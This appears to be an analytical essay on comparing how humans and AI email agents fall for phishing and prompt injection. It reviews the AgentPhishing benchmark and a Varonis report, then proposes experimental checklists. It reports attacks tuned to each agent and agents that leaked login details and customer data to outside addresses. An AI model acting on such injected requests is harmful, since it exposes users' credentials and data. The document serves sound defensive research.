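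Tan and colleagues' benchmark, AgentPhishing (October 2026), tests what happens when an attacker adapts the emails to the agent. The agent works as an inbox assistant and chooses what to do with each email. An email counts as detected if the agent reports, archives or ignores it, or unsubscribes. The agent counts as complying if it chooses to click a link, chooses to provide information, or drafts an unsafe reply. The test records these choices without carrying them out.

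Tan and colleagues began with messages from old public collections. Six agents detected every phishing email and complied with none. The researchers then used newly written emails, first untuned and then tuned to each agent.

| Agent | Detected, untuned | Detected, tuned | Complied, untuned | Complied, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 92% | 0% | 8% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 17% | 8% | 58% |
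| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 25% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 45% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Each tuned percentage comes from only 11 or 12 phishing emails. Qwen's 83% is 10 out of 12, which is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 95%. The tuned figures also come from the most successful of up to 25 rounds of revision, so some of that success was probably luck. Neither problem could plausibly explain a fall in detection from 92% to zero.

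The perfect scores on the old emails are harder to interpret. Collections such as TREC-05 and CEAS-08 have been public for years, so the emails may have been in the models' training data. Old phishing may also just be easy to spot, and names such as Ling-Spam and SpamAssassin suggest that some of the emails were ordinary junk mail.

The untuned new emails give a partial check for leakage, since the models could not have seen them before. Three agents detected all of them, so those agents didn't need to remember old messages to do well. The other three missed between 8% and 25%, which could be because the new emails were harder or because leakage had raised these agents' scores on the old ones. Testing the agents on reworded versions of the old emails would help separate these explanations.

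Gemini 3.5 Flash complied with none of the emails tuned to it, but with 18% of those tuned to Qwen and 17% of those tuned to Grok, so the search against Gemini had missed attacks that worked. Claude Sonnet 5 detected all of the roughly 70 phishing emails from the six tuned sets. This is stronger evidence than no failures on a single set, though its true failure rate could still be around 4%.

Tan and colleagues then gave nine other agents a set of 20 emails based on what had worked against the first six. All nine received the same 11 phishing emails and nine harmless ones.

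| Agent | Phishing detected (of 11) | Complied (of 11) | Harmless emails reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 11 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen-Turbo | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Qwen-Max | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Four of the nine models detected under 10% of the phishing emails and complied with over 45%. Nobody had tuned the emails to these four, so luck in the tuning can't have inflated their failure rates. The other five did well, but some also treated harmless email as suspicious. GPT-5.6, for example, reported five of the nine harmless messages.

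An agent gets credit for "detecting" a phishing email when it archives it, even if it noticed nothing wrong. The published figures imply that Claude Opus 4.8 reported, archived, ignored or unsubscribed from all 20 emails, so its perfect detection rate doesn't show that it could tell phishing emails from harmless ones. The separate record of its reports is more informative. It reported ten of the 11 phishing emails and four of the nine harmless ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 took a safe action on all 11 phishing emails but still drafted one reply that the scoring rules judged unsafe.

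### "As naive as people"

The summary of Fadilpašić's *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (2026), an article in TechRadar, reads "AI agents are as naive as people, report reveals". The report is the one by Varonis, which built a single email agent on a platform called OpenClaw. The agent ran on either Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.4 and had either general instructions or the same instructions with a warning about phishing. Varonis tried four scenarios:

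- A message from "Dan", supposedly the team leader, asked for login details during an emergency. The agent sent them to an outside Gmail address, with or without the warning.
- A casual message asked for a customer list. The agent sent details of 247 business customers, again with or without the warning.
- An email offered a $100 gift card. Without the warning, the agent opened the fake site and entered invented details before recognising the fraud. With the warning, it refused at once.
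- An email asked the agent to authorise a malicious app through a genuine Google login page. The agent investigated the app and stopped, with or without the warning.

These results are a good reason not to give an agent like this access to passwords. But they can't show that agents are as naive as people, because Varonis tested no people. The results also don't include a failure rate that we could compare with a human one. Even if they did, almost any rate would match the human rate in some study, because published human phishing rates run from under 2% to over 70%.

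Varonis concludes, more cautiously than the headline, that agents are better than people at spotting suspicious links and fake login pages but worse at noticing that a colleague's request is odd. This fits the four scenarios, but the claim about people is again an assumption. In Jagatic and colleagues' experiment, 72% of students gave their password to a site after an email that seemed to come from a friend, so people's social instincts don't always protect them.

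Varonis's four scenarios are too few to establish which features of a message matter. Varonis attributes the first failure to urgency, because the agent put solving the emergency before checking the sender, but the second request was relaxed and also worked. In AgentPhishing, urgent emails were slightly less likely than others to get agents to comply (a correlation of −0.15).

The same models also did better in AgentPhishing than Varonis' results would suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with none of the 11 phishing emails in the nine-agent test, but it handed over the login details and the customer list in Varonis' test. The two tests used different messages, so this isn't a clean comparison. Tan and colleagues also showed the agent one email at a time and asked what to do, while Varonis gave it a full mailbox, tools and a job. An agent may be more careful when its only task is to judge a message,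 as people are when a researcher asks them to look for phishing.

### A matched study

A fair study would test both people and agents on two sets of messages, one tuned to people and one tuned to agents, since either set alone would favour the group it wasn't tuned to.

Participants could work a half-day shift as an email assistant at an invented company. People and agents would get the same mailbox, staff list, calendar and earlier correspondence, so both could check whether a request made sense. They would have the same permissions to read shared files, open links and send email. Each would deal with about 40 legitimate messages and one malicious message, which is more realistic than an inbox that is half phishing. Half of the people and half of the agent runs would get an identically worded warning about fraud.

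The harmful outcome would be a planted customer file reaching an outside address. The mail server can record this for both humans and machines, so nobody has to decide whether a reply counts as compliance. The researchers would also record how much of the legitimate work each group completed and how many harmless messages it reported.

The attackers need equal opportunities to tune their messages. They could write 30 emails for people and 30 for agents, test each one 40 times in a pilot, and keep the ten in each set that most often got the file. This would take 400 people, if each received three emails, and 1,200 agent runs spread over several models. The researchers would then use the chosen emails unchanged in the main study.

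The main study needs new people, and the closest equivalent for agents is a set of models that the attackers did not use for tuning, like the nine agents in AgentPhishing. Companies also need results for the models used in tuning, because a real attacker can often practise on the same model a company uses. Researchers should report those results separately.

About 200 people per set of messages would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 10% and 20%. The study would need more people if some of the ten emails worked much better than others. The agent runs should again cover several models.

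Suppose the study gave these invented results:

| Share who sent the file | Messages tuned to people | Messages tuned to agents |
|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 6% |
| Agents | 4% | 30% |

A journalist using only the first set could report that people are five times as easy to fool as agents, and one using only the second could report the reverse. When each side faces the messages tuned to it, agents fail somewhat more often than people, 30% against 20%. If agents had failed 30% of the time on both sets, they would have a general weakness that attackers could exploit without tuning messages to them.

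The more important set for a company is the one that better matches what attackers send. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen attackers use prompt injection widely, so messages written for people were the more urgent test. That will change if agents start handling more people's email.

Existing studies fill parts of this design:

| | Messages tuned to people | Messages tuned to agents |
|---|---|---|
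| People | Partly: phishing experiments with personalised emails | No data |
| Agents | Partly: PhishNChips | AgentPhishing and prompt-injection tests |

The first column is only partly filled because the emails were plausible or personalised, but nobody had repeatedly revised them based on how people responded. The filled cells also come from studies with different inboxes, permissions and outcomes, so we can't simply subtract one rate from another.

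Tan and colleagues did not show their emails to any human participants, so we don't know whether people would find them suspicious. Testing this would be worthwhile even without the rest of the study, because many companies plan to have a person approve an agent's riskier actions. If people easily spot the messages that fool agents, that person is a useful safeguard. If the same messages fool both, approval will add much less protection than the companies expect.

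## Checklists for human–machine experiments

A matched study of phishing involves many decisions about the inbox, the warnings, the attackers and the scoring, and it is easy to overlook one. Several groups of researchers have published checklists for such decisions. None wrote theirs for comparing human and machine vulnerability, but together the lists cover much of what such a comparison involves.

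### Funke and colleagues: five points

Funke and colleagues wrote their checklist for researchers who want to learn how people and networks see, not just how often each is right.

1. *Isolate the property.* People and networks differ in many ways at once, so a difference in their results rarely has one obvious cause. Researchers can build a network that has to work in the way they want to study, such as one that can use only small patches of an image. They should still state where the results depend on other things, such as how they trained it.
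2. *Align the conditions.* Researchers should make the two tests as similar as they can, state the differences that remain and allow for them in the analysis.
3. *Separate necessary from sufficient mechanisms.* One team found that a network reproduced the "rotating snakes" illusion, in which a still picture seems to turn. People need small eye movements or blinks to see the illusion, and the network had neither. It must have produced the effect in some other way, so its success doesn't explain what people do.
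4. *Test generalisation.* Training networks on photos repainted in different artistic styles helped them to cope with several kinds of distortion. Funke and colleagues thought it unlikely to help against adversarial attacks.
5. *Resist human bias.* The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described toy vehicles that follow very simple rules. To an onlooker, they seem to move out of fear, aggression or love.

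The third and fourth points matter for security too. Suppose a clerk and an agent both reject a forged invoice, the clerk because the supplier's bank details have changed and the agent because the sender's address is unfamiliar. If the attacker then breaks into the supplier's real email account, only the clerk's method will still work.

### Cowley and colleagues: measuring people

Cowley and colleagues wrote their framework for machine-learning researchers, who often have little training in psychology. It has three steps.

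The first step is to list what the task demands of people, such as memory and concentration, and what advantages people bring to it, such as reading and experience of the world. Researchers then change the task so that these demands and advantages don't distort the result.

Next, researchers should match the trials by giving people and machines the same items or, if that would take too long, items with the same main features and difficulty. They should also leave out items so frustrating that people stop trying, and check that the task works on ordinary screens.

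The last step is to follow normal practice in psychology:

- run a small pilot to check that people understand the task;
- recruit enough suitable people from outside the research team;
- put the trials in a random order and include some that reveal who isn't paying attention;
- report how much people varied, and ask them how hard they found the task;
- pay fairly and get ethical approval.

Cowley and colleagues tried this out on a test of learning from a single example. They showed 134 people five examples of each of five kinds of computer-generated object, and then one example of a sixth kind. Participants had to sort new objects into the six kinds. The objects were meaningless shapes, so nobody had seen anything like them before. The kinds were labelled with letters instead of names, and blurred reminder pictures reduced the strain on memory.

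On the easy trials, people correctly sorted 94.6% of objects from the five familiar kinds and 95.8% from the new kind. An algorithm scored 92.7% on the familiar kinds but only 54.4% on the new one.

The algorithm was weak, so this result isn't good evidence of a human talent for learning from one example. It labelled each object by finding the most similar examples in its memory, which held five of each familiar kind and one of the new kind. Cowley and colleagues attribute the gap to its poor handling of this imbalance, and a better algorithm might have closed much of it. Their framework covers only the human half of a comparison, and they say it isn't enough on its own.

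### STREAM and HumanVQA: what to report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model has knowledge that could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. It applies to the reports that developers publish with new models, and covers the quality of the reporting, not of the tests. Each item has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. Five items concern the human baseline, which is the human score that readers compare with the model's.

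| Item | Minimum | For full credit, also |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number and qualifications | How the testers recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Their results | A summary score | Its uncertainty, why the testers chose that statistic, and any differences from the model's test |
| Their conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | Their incentives, the time they actually took and any problems |
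| If there is no baseline: why not | A brief reason | Supporting details |
| If there is no baseline: what to use instead | Another reference point, such as a stronger model | Why it is valid, and the main doubts about it |

Incentives matter because people who don't try hard perform below their ability. In a test of dangerous knowledge, this makes the model look more dangerous than it is, and in a phishing test it would make people look easier to fool than they are. McCaslin and colleagues also warn about using earlier models as the only reference point, because each new model may look only slightly more capable than the last while the absolute level becomes worrying.

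Kang and colleagues make four recommendations for tests that ask people and models questions about pictures:

- As the standard condition, show people the question first and let them look for as long as they like. Of the four conditions in HumanVQA, this one is closest to how developers test models, and people agreed with one another most under it.
- Give people and models the same items, answer options and scoring.
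- If the answer depends on small details, let people zoom in or see the picture at full resolution. Otherwise, label the human score as limited by the display.
- Report the viewing time, question order, picture size and resolution, viewing distance, answer format, number of people per item and how far they agreed.

### What researchers report in practice

Kang and colleagues also checked the papers behind 101 sets of picture questions that developers use to test models. An AI model found the relevant passages, and a researcher verified every entry. Fifty-two of the papers had no human baseline. Another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested, so at most 21 gave both. One paper stated a time limit, and one stated the screen resolution.

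Because of these omissions, readers can't tell from the papers whether a model that "beats humans" was compared with people who had three seconds or three minutes. As Kang and colleagues point out, the omissions don't prove that the experiments were careless.

The companies' own reports have similar gaps. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, which they had all helped to write. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the minimum for some test. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question and stating what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. The companies wrote these reports before STREAM came out, so the results reflect normal practice, not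 a failure to follow the standard.

The Gemini report gave no human scores for its six tests. When Reed and colleagues added scores from other sources, the model was ahead of human experts on three tests and roughly level on the rest. But on one test, the experts took a harder version that required them to pick every correct answer, while the model had to pick only one. The easier version can hide real differences. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on it, but on the harder version o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

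### The missing attacker

None of these four lists was written for tests in which someone tries to fool both people and machines. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 checklist for testing a model's defences covers much of what is missing for machines. Researchers should state the attacker's goals, knowledge and powers, and assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. They should adapt their attacks to that defence rather than rely on attacks that the developer used in training. They should also check that doubling the attacker's search time doesn't produce more successes. If it does, the original search stopped too early and the model is weaker than it looked.

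| Topic | Funke and colleagues | Cowley and colleagues | McCaslin and colleagues | Kang and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Explaining how people and networks see | Measuring human performance | Reporting tests of dangerous knowledge | Human scores on picture questions | Testing a model's defences |
| Matching conditions for people and machines | Yes | Yes | Differences reported | Yes | No |
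| Who the people were | No | Yes | Yes | Number only | No |
| Safeguards on the model | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attacker's knowledge | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Number of attempts | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Tuning to the target | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Attacks on people | No | No | No | No | No |

STREAM gets "partly" three times because developers have to describe the threat, any attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and how thorough those attempts were. They also have to say whether they took the best of several answers. But the attacker here is the model's user, who wants dangerous information from it. The experts in the human baseline just answer questions, and nobody tries to deceive them.

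A study could therefore follow all four human–machine lists and still be badly misleading. In the experiment by Tan and colleagues, six agents detected every phishing email from old public collections, but four of the six missed more than half of the emails tuned to them. If researchers had tested people and agents on only the old emails, under identical conditions, with a large sample and a full report, they would have found nothing wrong with the agents.

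The largest gap is in the last row of the table. These checklists don't require researchers to report how hard the attacker tried to fool *people*, whether the attacker could revise a message that had failed, or what filters and approval steps protected the staff.

### A checklist for vulnerability studies

The checklist below combines the published advice with items that fill these gaps. It also draws on Chouldechova and colleagues, who recommend that researchers define what they are measuring, compare only quantities of the same kind, check that the test items fit the definition, and report the judge's errors separately for each system. Items marked "New" appear in none of these sources.

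| Question | What to report | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is the claim? | Whether it concerns safety in a job, the causes of failure or a missing ability, and what result would refute it | Chouldechova, McCaslin |
| 2. Who were the people? | Number, recruitment, experience, security training, incentives | Cowley, McCaslin |
| 3. What was the machine? | Model version, instructions and tools; number of models and training runs | McCaslin; number of models and runs is new |
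| 4. What protected each side? | Filters, warnings and approval steps, and which of them were on | McCaslin and Carlini for models; new for people |
| 5. What were the conditions? | What each side saw, for how long, how it could answer, its other work, and whether it expected an attack | Funke, Cowley, Kang; the last two parts are new |
| 6. Where did the items come from? | Who wrote or chose them, and whether either side's failures influenced the choice | Chouldechova for fit to the definition; selection by failure is new |
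| 7. What did the attacker want and know? | Goal, access to the target, and permitted changes | Carlini for models; new for people |
| 8. How many attempts were there? | Success after one, a few and many attempts, and the feedback after each | Carlini for models; new for people |
| 9. Whom did the attacker tune the attacks to? | Results for each side on attacks tuned to people and on attacks tuned to models | Carlini for models; new for people |
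| 10. What counted as success? | The outcome, the damage, what the percentage is a share of, and the judge's errors for each side | Chouldechova; damage is new |
| 11. How well did each side do its ordinary work? | Tasks completed and harmless messages blocked | Carlini for models; new for people |
| 12. How certain are the results? | Intervals that allow for variation among people, items and models | Cowley and McCaslin for intervals; the three sources of variation are new |

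"New" here applies only to checklists. Researchers have studied most of these problems individually, and some have handled them well.

A few checklist items can be enough to show what is wrong with a published comparison. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* compared agents given the least favourable instructions with average results for people, a mismatch that items 3, 5 and 6 would have revealed.

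### The headline again

Without further details, the invented headline "5% of staff clicked, 20% of agents obeyed" supports only the conclusion that some staff and some agents failed.

Now suppose the company publishes the details. It sent one fake parcel notice to 1,000 staff. Fifty clicked, and ten of those entered a password. It also gave one agent 100 office tasks, each requiring it to read a document that contained a malicious instruction. The agent's usual filter was off. The attacker had up to ten attempts per task and could revise the instruction after each failure. The agent sent a confidential file to an outsider in 20 tasks, including three on the first attempt.

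| Conclusion | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% of these staff click on this email | Yes | The 95% interval is 3.8% to 6.5% |
| Without its filter, this agent fails on about 20% of such tasks within ten attempts | Yes | The 95% interval is 13% to 29% |
| Revising the instructions made them more effective | No | Ten independent attempts with a 3% chance each would succeed on 26% of tasks |
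| Agents are four times as easy to fool as staff | No | The attacker had ten attempts against one, tuned the attacks only to the agent, and needed a file from it but only a click from staff (items 8 to 10) |
| The company should give the job to staff | No | It doesn't know how the agent does with its filter on, what each failure costs or who does the ordinary work better (items 4, 10 and 11) |
| AI models are more vulnerable than people | No | The study covers one agent and one company (items 2 and 3) |

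Counting only first attempts doesn't fix the comparison. The agent then fails 3% of the time, less than the 5% of staff who clicked but more than the 1% who gave away a password. Sending a file is arguably closer to giving away a password than to clicking, but the two don't do the same damage. Three failures in 100 are also compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 8.5%, so neither difference is reliable.

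The company could still use the study. It has found 20 documents that make its agent leak files, and it can test the agent on them again with the filter on.

### Objections to checklists

Experimenters can't match conditions for humans and machines perfectly. Funke and colleagues call equal conditions "exceedingly challenging" to achieve, and Cowley and colleagues don't claim to have achieved them. Some people in Cowley and colleagues' experiment may have compared each new object directly with the blurred reminders, although they were instructed not to.

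An imperfect match can still support a conclusion if we know which side it favoured. People in HumanVQA could not zoom in, but under the best of the four conditions they still outscored 14 of the 20 models. The lack of zoom can't explain that lead. Researchers should therefore list each remaining difference and say which way it probably pushes the result.

A second objection is that matching can make a test unlike real use. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each sorted 146 emails into phishing and legitimate. They labelled 25.3% of the phishing emails as legitimate and 11.2% of the legitimate ones as phishing. A model could sort the same emails, so the conditions would be easy to match. But like other laboratory results on phishing, the 25.3% figure is a poor estimate of how many people would click at work.

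This is a good reason to decide on the claim first (item 1), since a company choosing between a clerk and an agent needs realistic conditions more than matched ones. Running both kinds of test can be worthwhile. If the agent does better than the clerk in the matched test but worse in the realistic one, its instructions or workload may be the problem, and the company can change those.

The third objection is that people fill in checklists without thinking. Carlini and colleagues put "Do not mindlessly follow this list" at the top of theirs. They warned that a useless defence could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defences known at the time did not. They also expected researchers to make different mistakes in future, so they planned to keep updating the list.

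Animal research provides some evidence on whether checklists improve reporting. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* describes an experiment with 1,689 manuscripts submitted to *PLOS ONE*. For about half of them, the journal asked for a completed checklist based on ARRIVE, a set of guidelines for reporting animal experiments. No manuscript in either group followed the guidelines fully, though this was a strict standard because the assessors checked 108 details. The checklist group did better on only one part of the guidelines. In that group, 74.1% of manuscripts properly described how the animals were kept, compared with 52.1% in the other group.

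Completed checklists can also be wrong. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* found only three papers that came with one, and the claims on those checklists did not always match the text of the papers.

Compulsory checklists may work better than voluntary ones. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* found that the reporting of sample-size calculations, randomisation and blinding improved by at least 65% where a checklist was mandatory and by at most 25% where it wasn't. The study wasn't a randomised experiment, so other differences between the journals may have contributed, but it still suggests that journals should require answers to their checklists and check them.

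Checklist items may also work better if they require specific numbers. An author can tick "We considered the attacker's resources" without having done so. Bluffing is harder if the author must report how many attempts the attacker had against each person and each model, because a missing number is easy to spot and the author would have to lie to give a false one.
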